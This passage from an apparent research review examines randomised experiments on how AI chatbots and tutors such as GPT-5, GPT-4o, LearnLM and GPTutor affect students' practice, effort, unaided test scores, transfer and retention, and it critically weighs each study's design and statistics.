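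The first two experiments used fraction problems. In the first, participants did 12 practice problems, from simple sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to calculations with several steps. The AI group then solved 57% of the three test problems, while the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more test problems.

That is a large gap for such a short session, but the experiment had a selection flaw. It didn't start with unassisted problems, so the researchers had no measure of participants' initial skill with fractions. They could only judge who was able and willing to do fractions from the practice problems, which GPT-5 could answer for one group. People who couldn't add fractions, or weren't trying, would be easy to spot and exclude in the control group but hard to spot in the AI group. More weak participants would then remain in the AI group, and it would do worse on the test even if the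 AI had no effect.

In the second experiment, which was about twice as large, everyone first did three problems alone, before learning which group they were in, so the researchers could screen both groups on the same evidence. The control group also had a side panel of tips on fractions, which was removed before the test, so both groups lost a resource. With these corrections, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. On a three-problem test, that is about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The AI group again skipped problems slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

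People might also have dropped out of the two groups at different rates. If weak participants had quit on learning that they would have to work alone, the remaining control group would have been unusually good. There was some sign of an imbalance, since 59% of the AI group had missed at least one of the three opening problems, compared with 54% of the control group. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only those who had got all three right, about 140 in each group. The gap remained, with the AI group solving 78% of the test problems and the control group 85%. Their skip rates, 7% and 5%, were again too similar to tell apart.

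The third experiment replaced fractions with reading. Its 201 participants, all in the United States, read pairs of short texts and chose how the author of one would respond to the other, as in the reading section of the SAT, a US college admissions test. They did one question alone, then five with GPT-5 or with a panel of reading tips, then three with neither. After excluding people who failed an attention check or got the first question wrong, the researchers had 168 left. The AI group answered 76% of the test questions correctly and the control group 89%, a difference of 0.42 SD. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%. (The researchers also counted an answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.)

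A skipped problem counted as wrong, so skips account for part of the gap in correct answers. They make up 7 of the 13 points in the reading experiment, but much less of the gap in the second fraction experiment. There, among participants who did well on the opening problems, the AI group's solve rate was 7 points lower but its skip rate was only 2 points higher, so most of the difference came from wrong answers. The evidence for worse unassisted performance is therefore stronger than the evidence for reduced persistence, which depends on the flawed first experiment and the small third one. Skipping one of three questions in a short online study is also a weak measure of persistence, and may have little to do with whether a student sticks at calculus for a year.

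### Why might performance drop?

The simplest explanation is that the AI users practiced less. People in the control groups worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems themselves before the test, while someone who copied every answer from the AI had worked through none. The first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared in the practice set, and the second test problem reused the sum 2/3 + 1/4, which a control participant had probably worked out a few minutes earlier. If less practice fully explains the result, the AI didn't damage anyone's ability but replaced practice that would have improved it, and spending fifteen minutes on something unrelated might have had the same effect. Neither the Turkish trial nor the online experiments had a group that did so, so they don't show whether the AI users got worse or only failed to improve.

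Lost practice would explain the Turkish result well, because the exam problems matched the practice problems one for one. It also fits some evidence from ordinary study. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a 2026 preprint by Rismanchian and colleagues, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which draws on records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. After ChatGPT's release, students got more word problems right when unsupervised but did worse on them in supervised exams. The researchers couldn't see whether students had used AI, so its role is inferred from the timing and from the fact that word problems are easy to hand to a chatbot.

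Less practice is a weaker explanation for the reading experiment, because adults don't become much better readers by answering five questions. The questions all followed a similar format, though, and the control group may have got used to it. A difference in effort seems more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could reduce effort. After a few instant answers, people may expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels slower and harder than it did before. They also don't find out what they can do when they struggle, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are plausible, but the skip and solve rates don't test either directly.

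Some of the effect may also have come from the instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. They encouraged the AI group to use the AI, and told them they could ask it for hints, answers or solutions. When the test began, many control participants probably had paper in front of them and had settled into working carefully. In the reading experiment, too, the researchers urged only the control group to take its time. Giving both groups the same advice would have ruled out this explanation.

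People may instead have done badly because losing the tool threw them off. The instructions did warn the AI groups that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, and in the second and third experiments the control groups lost their panel of tips. But the panel for fractions only repeated worked solutions everyone had already seen, so losing it was hardly comparable to losing a tool that solves the problem for you. The Turkish trial is more useful here because, after the first session, students knew that an exam without AI would follow every practice period, and the harm appears in the combined results from all four sessions.

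Removing an AI doesn't always lower performance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then all answered questions without it. Less-educated participants who had used the AI did modestly better than those who had not. But the questions were about the task they had just finished, so remembering what the AI had said would have helped. The researchers call the effect "carry over" rather than learning, because participants never had to do a new task alone.

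The most obvious objection to the online experiments is that the stakes were low. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so a person who skipped a problem lost nothing and finished sooner. This was true of both groups, so low stakes alone can't create a difference between them, but they could enlarge one. Someone slightly less inclined to make an effort after using AI might skip a problem in a paid survey but still try it in an exam that matters.

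The Turkish exam counted towards students' grades, and GPT Base still lowered their marks, so the harm isn't confined to people with no reason to try. However, the practice marks counted too, which may have encouraged students to copy answers from GPT Base. GPT Tutor was designed to prevent this. Teachers who mark homework create the same incentive to copy. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, Hamsa Bastani said teachers' worries about copied homework were one reason for the study.

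The evidence suggests that lost practice was the main cause in Turkey, and that reduced effort probably also contributed in the online experiments. People in both settings took the test within minutes of losing the AI, so we can't tell from these results whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second fraction experiment, about 61% of the AI group mainly asked GPT-5 for answers, while others asked for hints or explanations. Those who mainly asked for answers did worse on the test than every other group, and worse than they had done on the opening problems.

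Because participants chose how to use the AI, we can't conclude that asking for answers caused the drop or that asking for hints would have prevented it. A person who wants to finish quickly will ask for answers during practice and then rush or skip the test, and would probably have done badly without any AI. A person who enjoys working things out is more likely to ask for a hint and to keep trying later.

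Comparing people with their own earlier scores partly solves this problem, because it accounts for how good they were at fractions at the start. It doesn't account for how interested they were, or for people who started carefully and got bored halfway through. The test was also harder than the opening problems, which each needed only one operation, so people who had put in little effort during practice would tend to fall further behind.

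Liu and colleagues treat the pattern as tentative. To find out whether hints protect learning, researchers have to randomly assign students to get either hints or answers, as some later experiments have done.

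## Why do some students learn more with an ordinary chatbot and others less?

In the fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who mainly asked GPT-5 for answers did worse afterwards than people who asked for hints. Many researchers would say this depends on whether the chatbot complements the student's own work or replaces it. It complements the work when it explains a term so that the student can keep reading, or points out a gap in an argument she has written, and replaces it when it solves the exercise or drafts the essay. An ordinary chatbot will do either on request, so if they are right, the same chatbot could help one student and harm another.

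Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, turn this idea into a simple economic model. A student divides her effort on an essay between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge, and knowing more improves the essay, so even a student who cares only about the grade has a reason to learn. A chatbot that explains things makes each minute of research more productive, which encourages her to do more of it. But if the chatbot writes the essay, her knowledge no longer affects the grade, and she puts less effort into both research and writing.

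In the model, a student lets the chatbot write her essay when its version is good enough compared with what she would write herself. She is less willing to do so if she values the knowledge for its own sake. This implies that as chatbots improve, more students will be tempted to have them do the work.

### An essay on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes tested how an ordinary chatbot affected learning among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. Half the students, chosen at random, could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account (running GPT-4o) already open on their screens. About two-thirds of this group used it. All the students then took a five-question test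 without AI. A week later they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay on the same topic, again unaided. They had not known about this follow-up in advance.

On the first test, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and those allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD). Because the tests were short, both gaps amount to roughly four extra correct answers for every ten students. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include students who were allowed to use AI but didn't. For students who used ChatGPT, the estimated gains are 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later.

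Both results are somewhat uncertain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, for example by looking things up. Without the students who admitted to this, the immediate gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but chance could more easily explain that gain (p = 0.07). The estimate of the one-week gain has also changed. Contractor and Reyes put it at 0.27 SD in both their March and July 2026 drafts.

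Essay scores also favored the AI group. Graders who didn't know who had used AI rated that group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but ChatGPT had written some of the text. The second essays are better evidence because students wrote them alone. The AI group's scored 0.24 SD higher, though that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the AI group spent slightly less of it writing and slightly more reading and searching. The extra reading may explain the gain. The students in the lab had little else to do with the time they saved, whereas a student using ChatGPT at home can spend it on anything. The researchers had also told the students that their task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary chatbot can raise learning per minute of study but, as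 Contractor and Reyes acknowledge, not that students learn more when they are free to stop early.

A research assistant read students' ChatGPT conversations and grouped those students by how they had used it, to see whether this mattered. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations. The numbers of students are estimates based on the reported percentages.

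| What ChatGPT did | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, with AI | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the student's work | 43 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Supported some work and did some | 19 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Did the work | 6 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The bottom row fits the account. Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in much better essays but had no advantage a week later. However, there were only about six of them, and the result depends on who classified the students. In the July version, Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify the conversations, and it judged that 32% of users had ChatGPT do the work, compared with the research assistant's 9%. When they combined those students with the mixed users, the group scored 0.19 SD higher on the later test than the students without AI.

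The students in the middle row let ChatGPT write part of the essay, yet they did at least as well on both tests as those who used it only for support. This result is harder to reconcile with a simple rule against having ChatGPT draft. Perhaps the explanations these students also asked for made up for the lost writing practice.

### Learning Python

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, measured both how much material students covered and how much they learned. In two laboratory experiments at a German university, students had 45 minutes to work through 24 short units on programming in Python, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Some students, chosen at random, could ask ChatGPT for help, using a version (GPT-3.5) that could solve all the exercises. Everyone took a 20-question test without AI before and after the session, and earned one euro for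 each correct answer on the second test.

In two experiments, ChatGPT made no clear difference to how much students learned. In the first, with 107 students, the AI group improved by 5.4 questions and the others by 4.8. In the second, with 69 students, the AI group improved by 5.0 and the others by 4.2, and chance could explain the difference in both experiments.

The researchers ran the second experiment because software on the lab computers had accidentally blocked copying and pasting in the first, so anyone who wanted ChatGPT to solve an exercise had to type it out. When students could paste, they asked for about three more solutions each but no more explanations, so the extra typing had evidently put some students off asking for solutions. They made 42% of their requests for solutions without having attempted the exercise.

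Among students with ChatGPT, those who could paste finished 1.7 more exercises than those who couldn't. But they got 1.4 fewer test questions right than expected from the number of exercises they finished. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that students who use a chatbot to replace their own work cover more topics but understand each one less.

That conclusion partly reflects how the researchers measured understanding. A student who pastes in ChatGPT's solution gets credit for finishing the exercise even if she learned nothing from it, so she will seem to understand less per exercise than someone who finished the same number unaided. On the test itself, students who could paste did about as well as those who couldn't. Likewise, students who asked for more explanations understood more once the researchers adjusted for the number of exercises finished, but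 their unadjusted test results were no better.

Lehmann and colleagues found clearer harm in a field study of 113 students on two graduate programming courses in the Netherlands. They couldn't see who had used ChatGPT for homework, so they measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's solutions. Because a good student may write similar code without help, they also used ChatGPT's outages, whose timing the students couldn't choose. Heavier reliance on ChatGPT led to lower grades on later homework questions. Submitting one answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered every later grade by an estimated 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

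Copying answers could plausibly lower later grades, but the estimated effect can't be right for heavy users. Ten copied answers would take 0.6 off every later grade, when the average grade was 0.95. Students could also still use ChatGPT for the later homework, so it didn't test what they could do unassisted.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a large average loss in learning. The 52 participants already programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. All had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution.

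Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 SD. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports averages of around 50% for the AI group and 65% for the group without it. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster either, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from Trio itself. For example, a programmer who leaves out the keyword "await" gets a warning that part of the program never ran, and to fix it has to learn how Trio schedules tasks. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned much of what the quiz tested by dealing with such errors unaided.

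They also watched the screen recordings and found six patterns of use.

| Pattern of use | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
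| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Shen and Tamkin offer only weak evidence for their claim that the three high-scoring patterns preserve learning. The 12 people who followed those patterns averaged about 69%, not much above the 65% average for the whole group without AI. Those 12 were the better-scoring half of the AI users, so the fair comparison is with the better-scoring half of the group without AI, who presumably averaged well above 65%.

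The table also suggests that checking isn't always a safe use. Checking can mean that the AI confirms a result the programmer has worked out, or that it finds and repairs a fault she hasn't understood. The people who relied on it for repeated checks and repairs had the lowest scores, but the two people with the highest scores had let the AI write their code before they worked to understand it. Along with the mixed users at Middlebury, this suggests that whether students work to understand the first version may matter more than who produces it. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on about 20 people.

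Both experiments used GPT-4o, but the ordinary chatbot lowered scores here and raised them at Middlebury. One likely reason is that the participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150, so nobody earned more by learning. The Middlebury students had a fixed amount of time and a financial reason to learn. This fits the economic model, in which people hand over their work when they place little value on the knowledge. But the tasks were also very different. Reading an explanation may be a good way to learn about carbon capture, while learning to program probably takes more practice.

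### Does the type of use cause the difference?

As in the fraction experiment, participants in both of these trials chose how to use the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore treats the contrast between patterns of use as only descriptive, although it treats the average loss in the programming trial as a causal effect.

Repeatedly asking for repairs may have kept some of the programmers from learning Trio. But people who struggle with Trio also have more broken code to ask about, so poor understanding may have caused the requests. This group took the longest, which fits both explanations. Differences in motivation could also explain some of the contrast, both here and among the people who asked GPT-5 for answers or hints.

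A better experiment would randomly assign students to different ways of using AI. One group could get only full solutions, another only explanations of the ideas, a third whatever it asked for, and a fourth no AI. All four would have the same study time, and the three with AI would use the same accurate model. The researchers would read the conversations to check that students had used the tool as intended, then test everyone without AI, immediately and again some weeks later. If the explanation group did better than the solution group, motivation couldn't account for the difference.

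Even a trial of this kind would leave some doubt about the mechanism. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such trials randomise what the software offers, not how students think. A student given an explanation can still skim it passively, and a student given a full solution can study it until she is able to reproduce it.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool and randomly steered some of them towards a particular way of using it. In four of these, the steering raised later test scores. The gain was 0.13 to 0.14 SD when pupils had to take notes alongside the AI, 0.22 SD with written guidance on how to use it, and 0.78 SD with a structured sequence of prompts. The fourth is the Turkish trial, where students using GPT Tutor scored 0.18 SD higher than those using GPT Base, though GPT Tutor also had the correct answers.

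The other two experiments found no gain. In one, students learned no more from a programming tutor with guardrails than from ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't rise. The second result is some evidence against the account, since the students did replace less of their work. The change may have been too small to affect their scores, or they may have found other ways to avoid thinking. Overall, the experiments are better evidence than the comparisons between self-selected users, and they make it likely that the type of use itself has some effect.

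Students can be taught to ask better questions, but the habit may not last. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) tested brief instruction of this kind in an introductory programming course. One measure was how well students' prompts set out the role the AI should play. Immediately after the instruction, that score had risen by 46 to 60 percentage points in three of the four groups and hardly at all in the fourth. By a later test, the same three groups had kept gains of only 5 to 23 points. These scores measure prompt quality, and students who write better prompts don't necessarily learn more.

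### Which students are most at risk?

In theory, beginners have the most to lose. They are less able to do the work themselves, so a finished solution is more tempting, and they know too little to ask a precise question or notice a mistake. The German experiments partly support this. Having ChatGPT raised test scores by about 2.6 questions among students who had scored above the median on the first test, but hardly at all among those below it, so the gap between the groups widened. Lehmann and colleagues say that ChatGPT harmed the weaker group, but they found this only after adjusting for how many exercises students finished.

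The Middlebury results are similar. In the July analysis, access to AI raised immediate test scores by only about 0.05 SD for students whose college grades were in the bottom quarter, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 SD in the other three quarters. Each quarter contained only about 50 students, so these estimates are rough. Stronger pupils also gained more from the AI lessons in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones.

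Shen and Tamkin's results don't fit this pattern. Programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, including those with seven or more years. The least experienced group had only four people, so the trial couldn't show whether novices lost more. It does suggest that general experience doesn't protect people who are learning something new, since even the most experienced programmers had never used Trio.

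These studies also measured different things. The German experiments tested knowledge of the subject, the Middlebury figures use college grades, and Shen and Tamkin counted years of programming. A student with excellent grades may know nothing about gene editing. Knowing something about the topic probably helps students use a chatbot well because they can tell which part they don't understand. Good grades may instead reflect study habits, such as trying a problem before asking for help.

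A student's reasons for doing the work may matter as much as what she already knows. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. The students most at risk are probably those who know little about a topic, have little interest in it and get credit for handing in finished work, but no experiment has yet varied all three factors.

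## Does the learning last and carry over to new problems?

Most of the tests described so far came within minutes of the practice, and many closely resembled it. A student who does well on such a test may have learned something she can still use on different problems next month, or she may just remember the last exercise. To find out which, researchers can make the test less like the practice or give it later. Either change usually shrinks the advantage of AI help, and sometimes eliminates it.

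### The next question and the next topic

Learning should carry over most easily to another task of the same kind. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial by Zhou and colleagues with 257 students on an introductory programming course at a European university. Certain errors prevent a program from running and produce a message that beginners often can't interpret. In the first half of each module, students in the AI group also got feedback on these errors from an LLM. When the researchers withdrew the feedback for the second half, almost all of its benefits disappeared. A similar trial by Pankiewicz and Baker, with 248 students, found no significant difference on a test afterwards. The feedback seems to have helped students get past individual errors without teaching them to deal with later ones.

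The UK trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, had better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on the trial, in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 used the mathematics platform Eedi in class for seven weeks in 2025. Eedi presents short units of multiple-choice questions and links each wrong option to a likely misconception. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and then retried the question.

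The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints and 74 to live tutoring by text chat. Each time one of those 74 needed help, the platform randomly assigned them a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message and could edit or replace it before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76% of these messages unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, such as a deleted emoji.

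The same 74 pupils had both kinds of tutoring, so differences between pupils could not distort the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors. But this also meant the trial couldn't show the effect of several weeks with only one kind. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM, and if they used these in their own sessions, the gap between LearnLM and human tutors would have narrowed.

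The table shows how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help, with 95% credible intervals (the range that probably contains the true rate) in brackets.

| Test | By guessing | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 33% | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Any remaining attempt in the unit | 67% | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
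| First question on the next topic | 25% | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

On the repeated question, LearnLM and the human tutors both beat the hints by more than 25 percentage points. On the next topic, LearnLM beat the hints by 10 points and the human tutors beat them by 4.5. Some drop is to be expected, since help with one topic can only partly prepare a pupil for another.

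LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, with an interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but doesn't justify calling the result "a clear advantage", as they do. They are almost certain that LearnLM beat the hints, but this may also be overconfident. The interval for hints is about as narrow as 2,000 or more independent answers would give, but the answers came from only 91 pupils, and answers from the same pupil tend to be alike.

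The show notes for *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*, an episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast, suggest why LearnLM might have done better. It kept prompting pupils to explain their thinking, whereas human tutors short of time tended to diagnose the mistake and fix it. The repeated questions annoyed some pupils. When tutors edited LearnLM's messages, the most common reason was to end the questioning when a pupil had already understood or was losing patience.

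### Why similar questions overstate transfer

Suppose a tutor has helped a student solve 3x + 5 = 20, and the test includes 4x + 7 = 31. She can get it right by repeating the same steps, subtracting the number standing alone on the left and then dividing by the number in front of x. A classmate who understands why those steps work will also get it right, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a student understands the method. But if the test includes 20 − 3x = 5, the first student may subtract 20, divide by 3 and answer −5 instead of 5.

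A repeated multiple-choice question is even less informative, because the student has already ruled out one of the four options. Pupils in the LearnLM trial also had several attempts in each unit, so a pupil who guessed every time would get an answer right in two out of three units.

Similar questions can also distort the comparison between groups. If a tutor has just talked a student through the exact misconception that the next question targets, the student has in effect been coached for the test. Students in the comparison group may have spent the same time on something equally useful that the test doesn't cover. This may partly explain why older tutoring software did so much better on locally written tests than on standardised ones in Kulik and Fletcher's review.

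The LearnLM researchers used the next topic as their best available test of lasting learning. It is a better test than the repeated question, but each Eedi unit builds on the one before and pupils moved on as soon as they finished a unit, so the "new" topic was closely related and usually came only minutes later.

### Course exams

A course exam covers weeks of material, and students have to choose the method themselves. Chen and colleagues studied a tutor called GPTutor in a discrete mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon, where students learn to write proofs (first reported in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, 2025). GPTutor had two parts. One required students to submit their own attempt at a proof, then highlighted the passages that needed work and commented on them. The other was a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions and give partial hints, but not answers. In a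 sample of 80 conversations, it never gave an answer, although some students pressed for one.

The researchers randomly gave 77 students access to GPTutor after the first midterm exam and another 78 access after the second. Students with and without GPTutor can therefore be compared only between the two exams. During that period, the group with access scored 2.7 points higher on homework (0.23 SD). Once everyone had access, the difference was no longer significant.

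On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the group with early access to the tutor scored 2.3 points lower than the other group. Chance could explain that difference, but the result implies a 95% interval from about 5.4 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so a worthwhile benefit is unlikely. The early group scored 2.5 points higher on the third midterm, which chance could also explain, and by then both groups had been using the tutor.

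The homework gain could have occurred without any learning, because students could paste in a draft proof, read the comments and correct it before submitting. Students were also free to use other AI tools for homework, so some of the comparison group may have been using ChatGPT. If so, the study shows only that GPTutor didn't raise exam scores more than the other tools available to students, not that AI feedback doesn't help.

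Students who used the chatbot more did worse on the third midterm, even after the researchers allowed for previous exam scores and students' confidence in their own ability. An extra 100 messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower. Use of the proof reviewer was not clearly related to exam scores. Chen and colleagues think this difference may be because the reviewer made students write something first, but they warn that students who were already struggling probably turned to the chatbot more often.

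*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that in another college study, an AI assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The most favourable exam result is still the gain on the school English exam in Nigeria, but those students had extra hours of English, whereas the Carnegie Mellon students were all taking the same course.

### A broad standardised test

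After the LearnLM trial, the researchers recommended a longer one that would keep each student on one kind of help and use an outside test. Eedi and Google DeepMind ran such a trial between April and July 2026. The plan is public in Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), which the company registered before the trial began. It assigned individual students to one of four groups for the whole trial. When a student made a mistake, she got one of the following:

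- Eedi's standard written explanation and practice
- a chat with a human tutor
- a chat with an AI tutor that knew the question, her answer and the likely misconception, with a human checking its messages
- the same, except that the AI also knew her past results and misconceptions

The main outcome was the score on Star Maths, a standardised test that adjusts the difficulty of its questions to the student's answers.

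The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports on 1,179 students in ten UK schools who used Eedi for 30 to 35 minutes a week. Students with an AI or human tutor answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for students with the standard help. The AI and human tutors were about equal, and giving the AI more information about the student made little difference. After ten weeks, however, students with AI tutors scored about the same on Star Maths as those with the standard help, and those with human tutors scored slightly lower.

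The 2025 and 2026 trials may not disagree, though The 74, an education news site, describes the 2026 tie between AI and human tutors as a shift. The AI's 2025 lead, 66.2% to 60.7%, was on questions about the next topic. The 2026 figures come from questions similar to the one the student had got wrong, and AI and human tutors were already about level on questions of that kind in 2025.

A gain of 14 points on follow-up questions can easily become too small to notice on a broad test. If the gain lasts in full and the tutored topics make up a tenth of the test, a student's total rises by 1.4 points out of 100, or 0.07 SD assuming an SD of 20 points. Tutoring also takes time. According to The 74, the human-tutor group probably scored slightly lower because tutored students covered less material in more depth.

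The trial was also too small to detect a gain of that size reliably. Eedi Labs designed it mainly to compare the two AI versions, with 375 students in each, and calculated a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between them. It planned for only 225 students in the standard-help group, so the chance of detecting an equally small benefit over standard help was lower. Effects of about 0.1 SD are normal for mathematics software, often after much more than the five or six hours these students had. The flat result therefore rules out a large benefit from adding conversation to Eedi's written help, but not a small one.

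Missing test scores add to the uncertainty. Eedi's *Launched* announced a trial with 1,525 students, but only 916 took Star Maths both before and after the trial. If the students who missed a test differed between groups, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

The average may also hide opposite effects for girls and boys. Girls with a tutor tended to do slightly better on Star Maths than girls without one, while boys with a tutor did worse, especially if the tutor was human. The researchers suggest that some boys may take a conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure. The difference between girls and boys is a tentative finding from splitting four groups into eight, and it needs repeating before anyone designs lessons around it.

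A standardised test can still closely resemble the practice students did. In *StudentBench*, AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, the graduate admissions test. But the AI tutors wrote their lesson plans and practice problems from each student's results on a GRE pre-test, so the lessons were aimed at the exam. The Eedi students were following their school's curriculum, so their lessons were not aimed at Star Maths.

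*Bridging the Gap*, from J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, describes a trial that should give a clearer answer. J-PAL lists about 5,900 students in 236 UK classes. During the 2026–27 school year, some will use Eedi's AI tutoring and the others will serve as a comparison group. The main outcome is again Star Maths.

### Days and weeks later

Evidence on retention is even harder to find. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a Stanford review of 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. The lasting gains they describe come from tests given three days to a week after the lesson, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI tools produce long-term gains.

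*An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) found a gain that was still present days later. Sixty US high-school students studied a textbook chapter on how the brain develops in adolescence. Half, chosen at random, read it as a PDF. The others used Learn Your Way, a Google research platform that uses AI to turn a chapter into shorter sections with quizzes, slides, audio lessons and diagrams, but is not a chat tutor. On a test straight afterwards, the median score was 9.5 out of 12 with Learn Your Way and 8 with the PDF. On a second test three to seven days later, taken by 58 of the students, the medians were 5 out of 6 with Learn Your Way and 4 with the PDF.

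The average difference on the later test was 0.7 points, or roughly 0.5 SD. It was statistically significant (p = 0.03) only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit but not harm. A conventional two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Heldreth and colleagues conclude that students in both groups forgot almost nothing, since their percentage scores barely changed. This is doubtful, because the later test had only three questions and differed from the first. Students also took it remotely, so some could have looked up the answers.

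It's unclear how much of the gain came from AI. The Learn Your Way group studied for 31 minutes on average and the PDF group for 22. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant relationship between study time and scores within either group, but with 30 students in each, they could easily have missed one. All the Learn Your Way students used quizzes, which are a form of retrieval practice. The PDF group had none, so a textbook with ordinary printed quizzes might have helped as much.

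Other follow-up tests had mixed results. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, Middlebury students kept a smaller gain after a week. A US school experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, included in Walker and colleagues' review, found no significant overall gain on its delayed test.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who programmed with ChatGPT scored 0.71 SD lower than students without AI on a quiz about the content straight after the session, and they were still behind 48 hours later. When asked right after the session to recall a line of code from their own submission, 85% of the students without AI did so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. The gap didn't grow over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. The recall question probably exaggerates the difference in learning,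 because people remember code they typed better than code they pasted, whether or not they understand it.

In *Fast and Forgettable*, Gardella and colleagues (2026) had 22 people write Python under time pressure, for 20 minutes with a human partner and 20 minutes with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The participants did significantly better work with Copilot. They redid the tasks alone a week later, and Walker and colleagues report no corresponding learning gain. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also doesn't show what they would have remembered after working alone, since both conditions involved help. Because the retest used the same tasks, it measured retention but not transfer.

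The longest delay before testing in these experiments was 45 days, in a 2025 trial by Barcaui with Brazilian undergraduates. Walker and colleagues report that AI helped the students finish a presentation more quickly but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. Only 85 students took that test because others had dropped out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups were alike.

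The students with AI had also studied for much less time, 3.2 hours compared with 5.8, so they may have learned just as much per hour and stopped sooner. If a teacher sets the same presentation as homework, students with AI will stop sooner there too, so the cause of the loss matters mainly for how to fix it. A teacher could make up for missing hours by asking for more work in the time saved, but that may not be enough if students learn less in each hour with AI. The Middlebury experiment supports the explanation that the students lost out by studying less, since students there spent equal time with and without AI and those with it learned slightly more. However, they were studying a different subject, and their follow-up came after one week instead of six.

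### Problems of a different kind

Few studies have tested far transfer. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of LLM tutoring and found that only 34 measured any effect on what learners could do, and that evidence was especially limited for transfer and delayed retention. The Eedi and Carnegie Mellon tests were broad, but students sitting a mathematics exam know to use mathematics, and usually know which part of the course a question belongs to.

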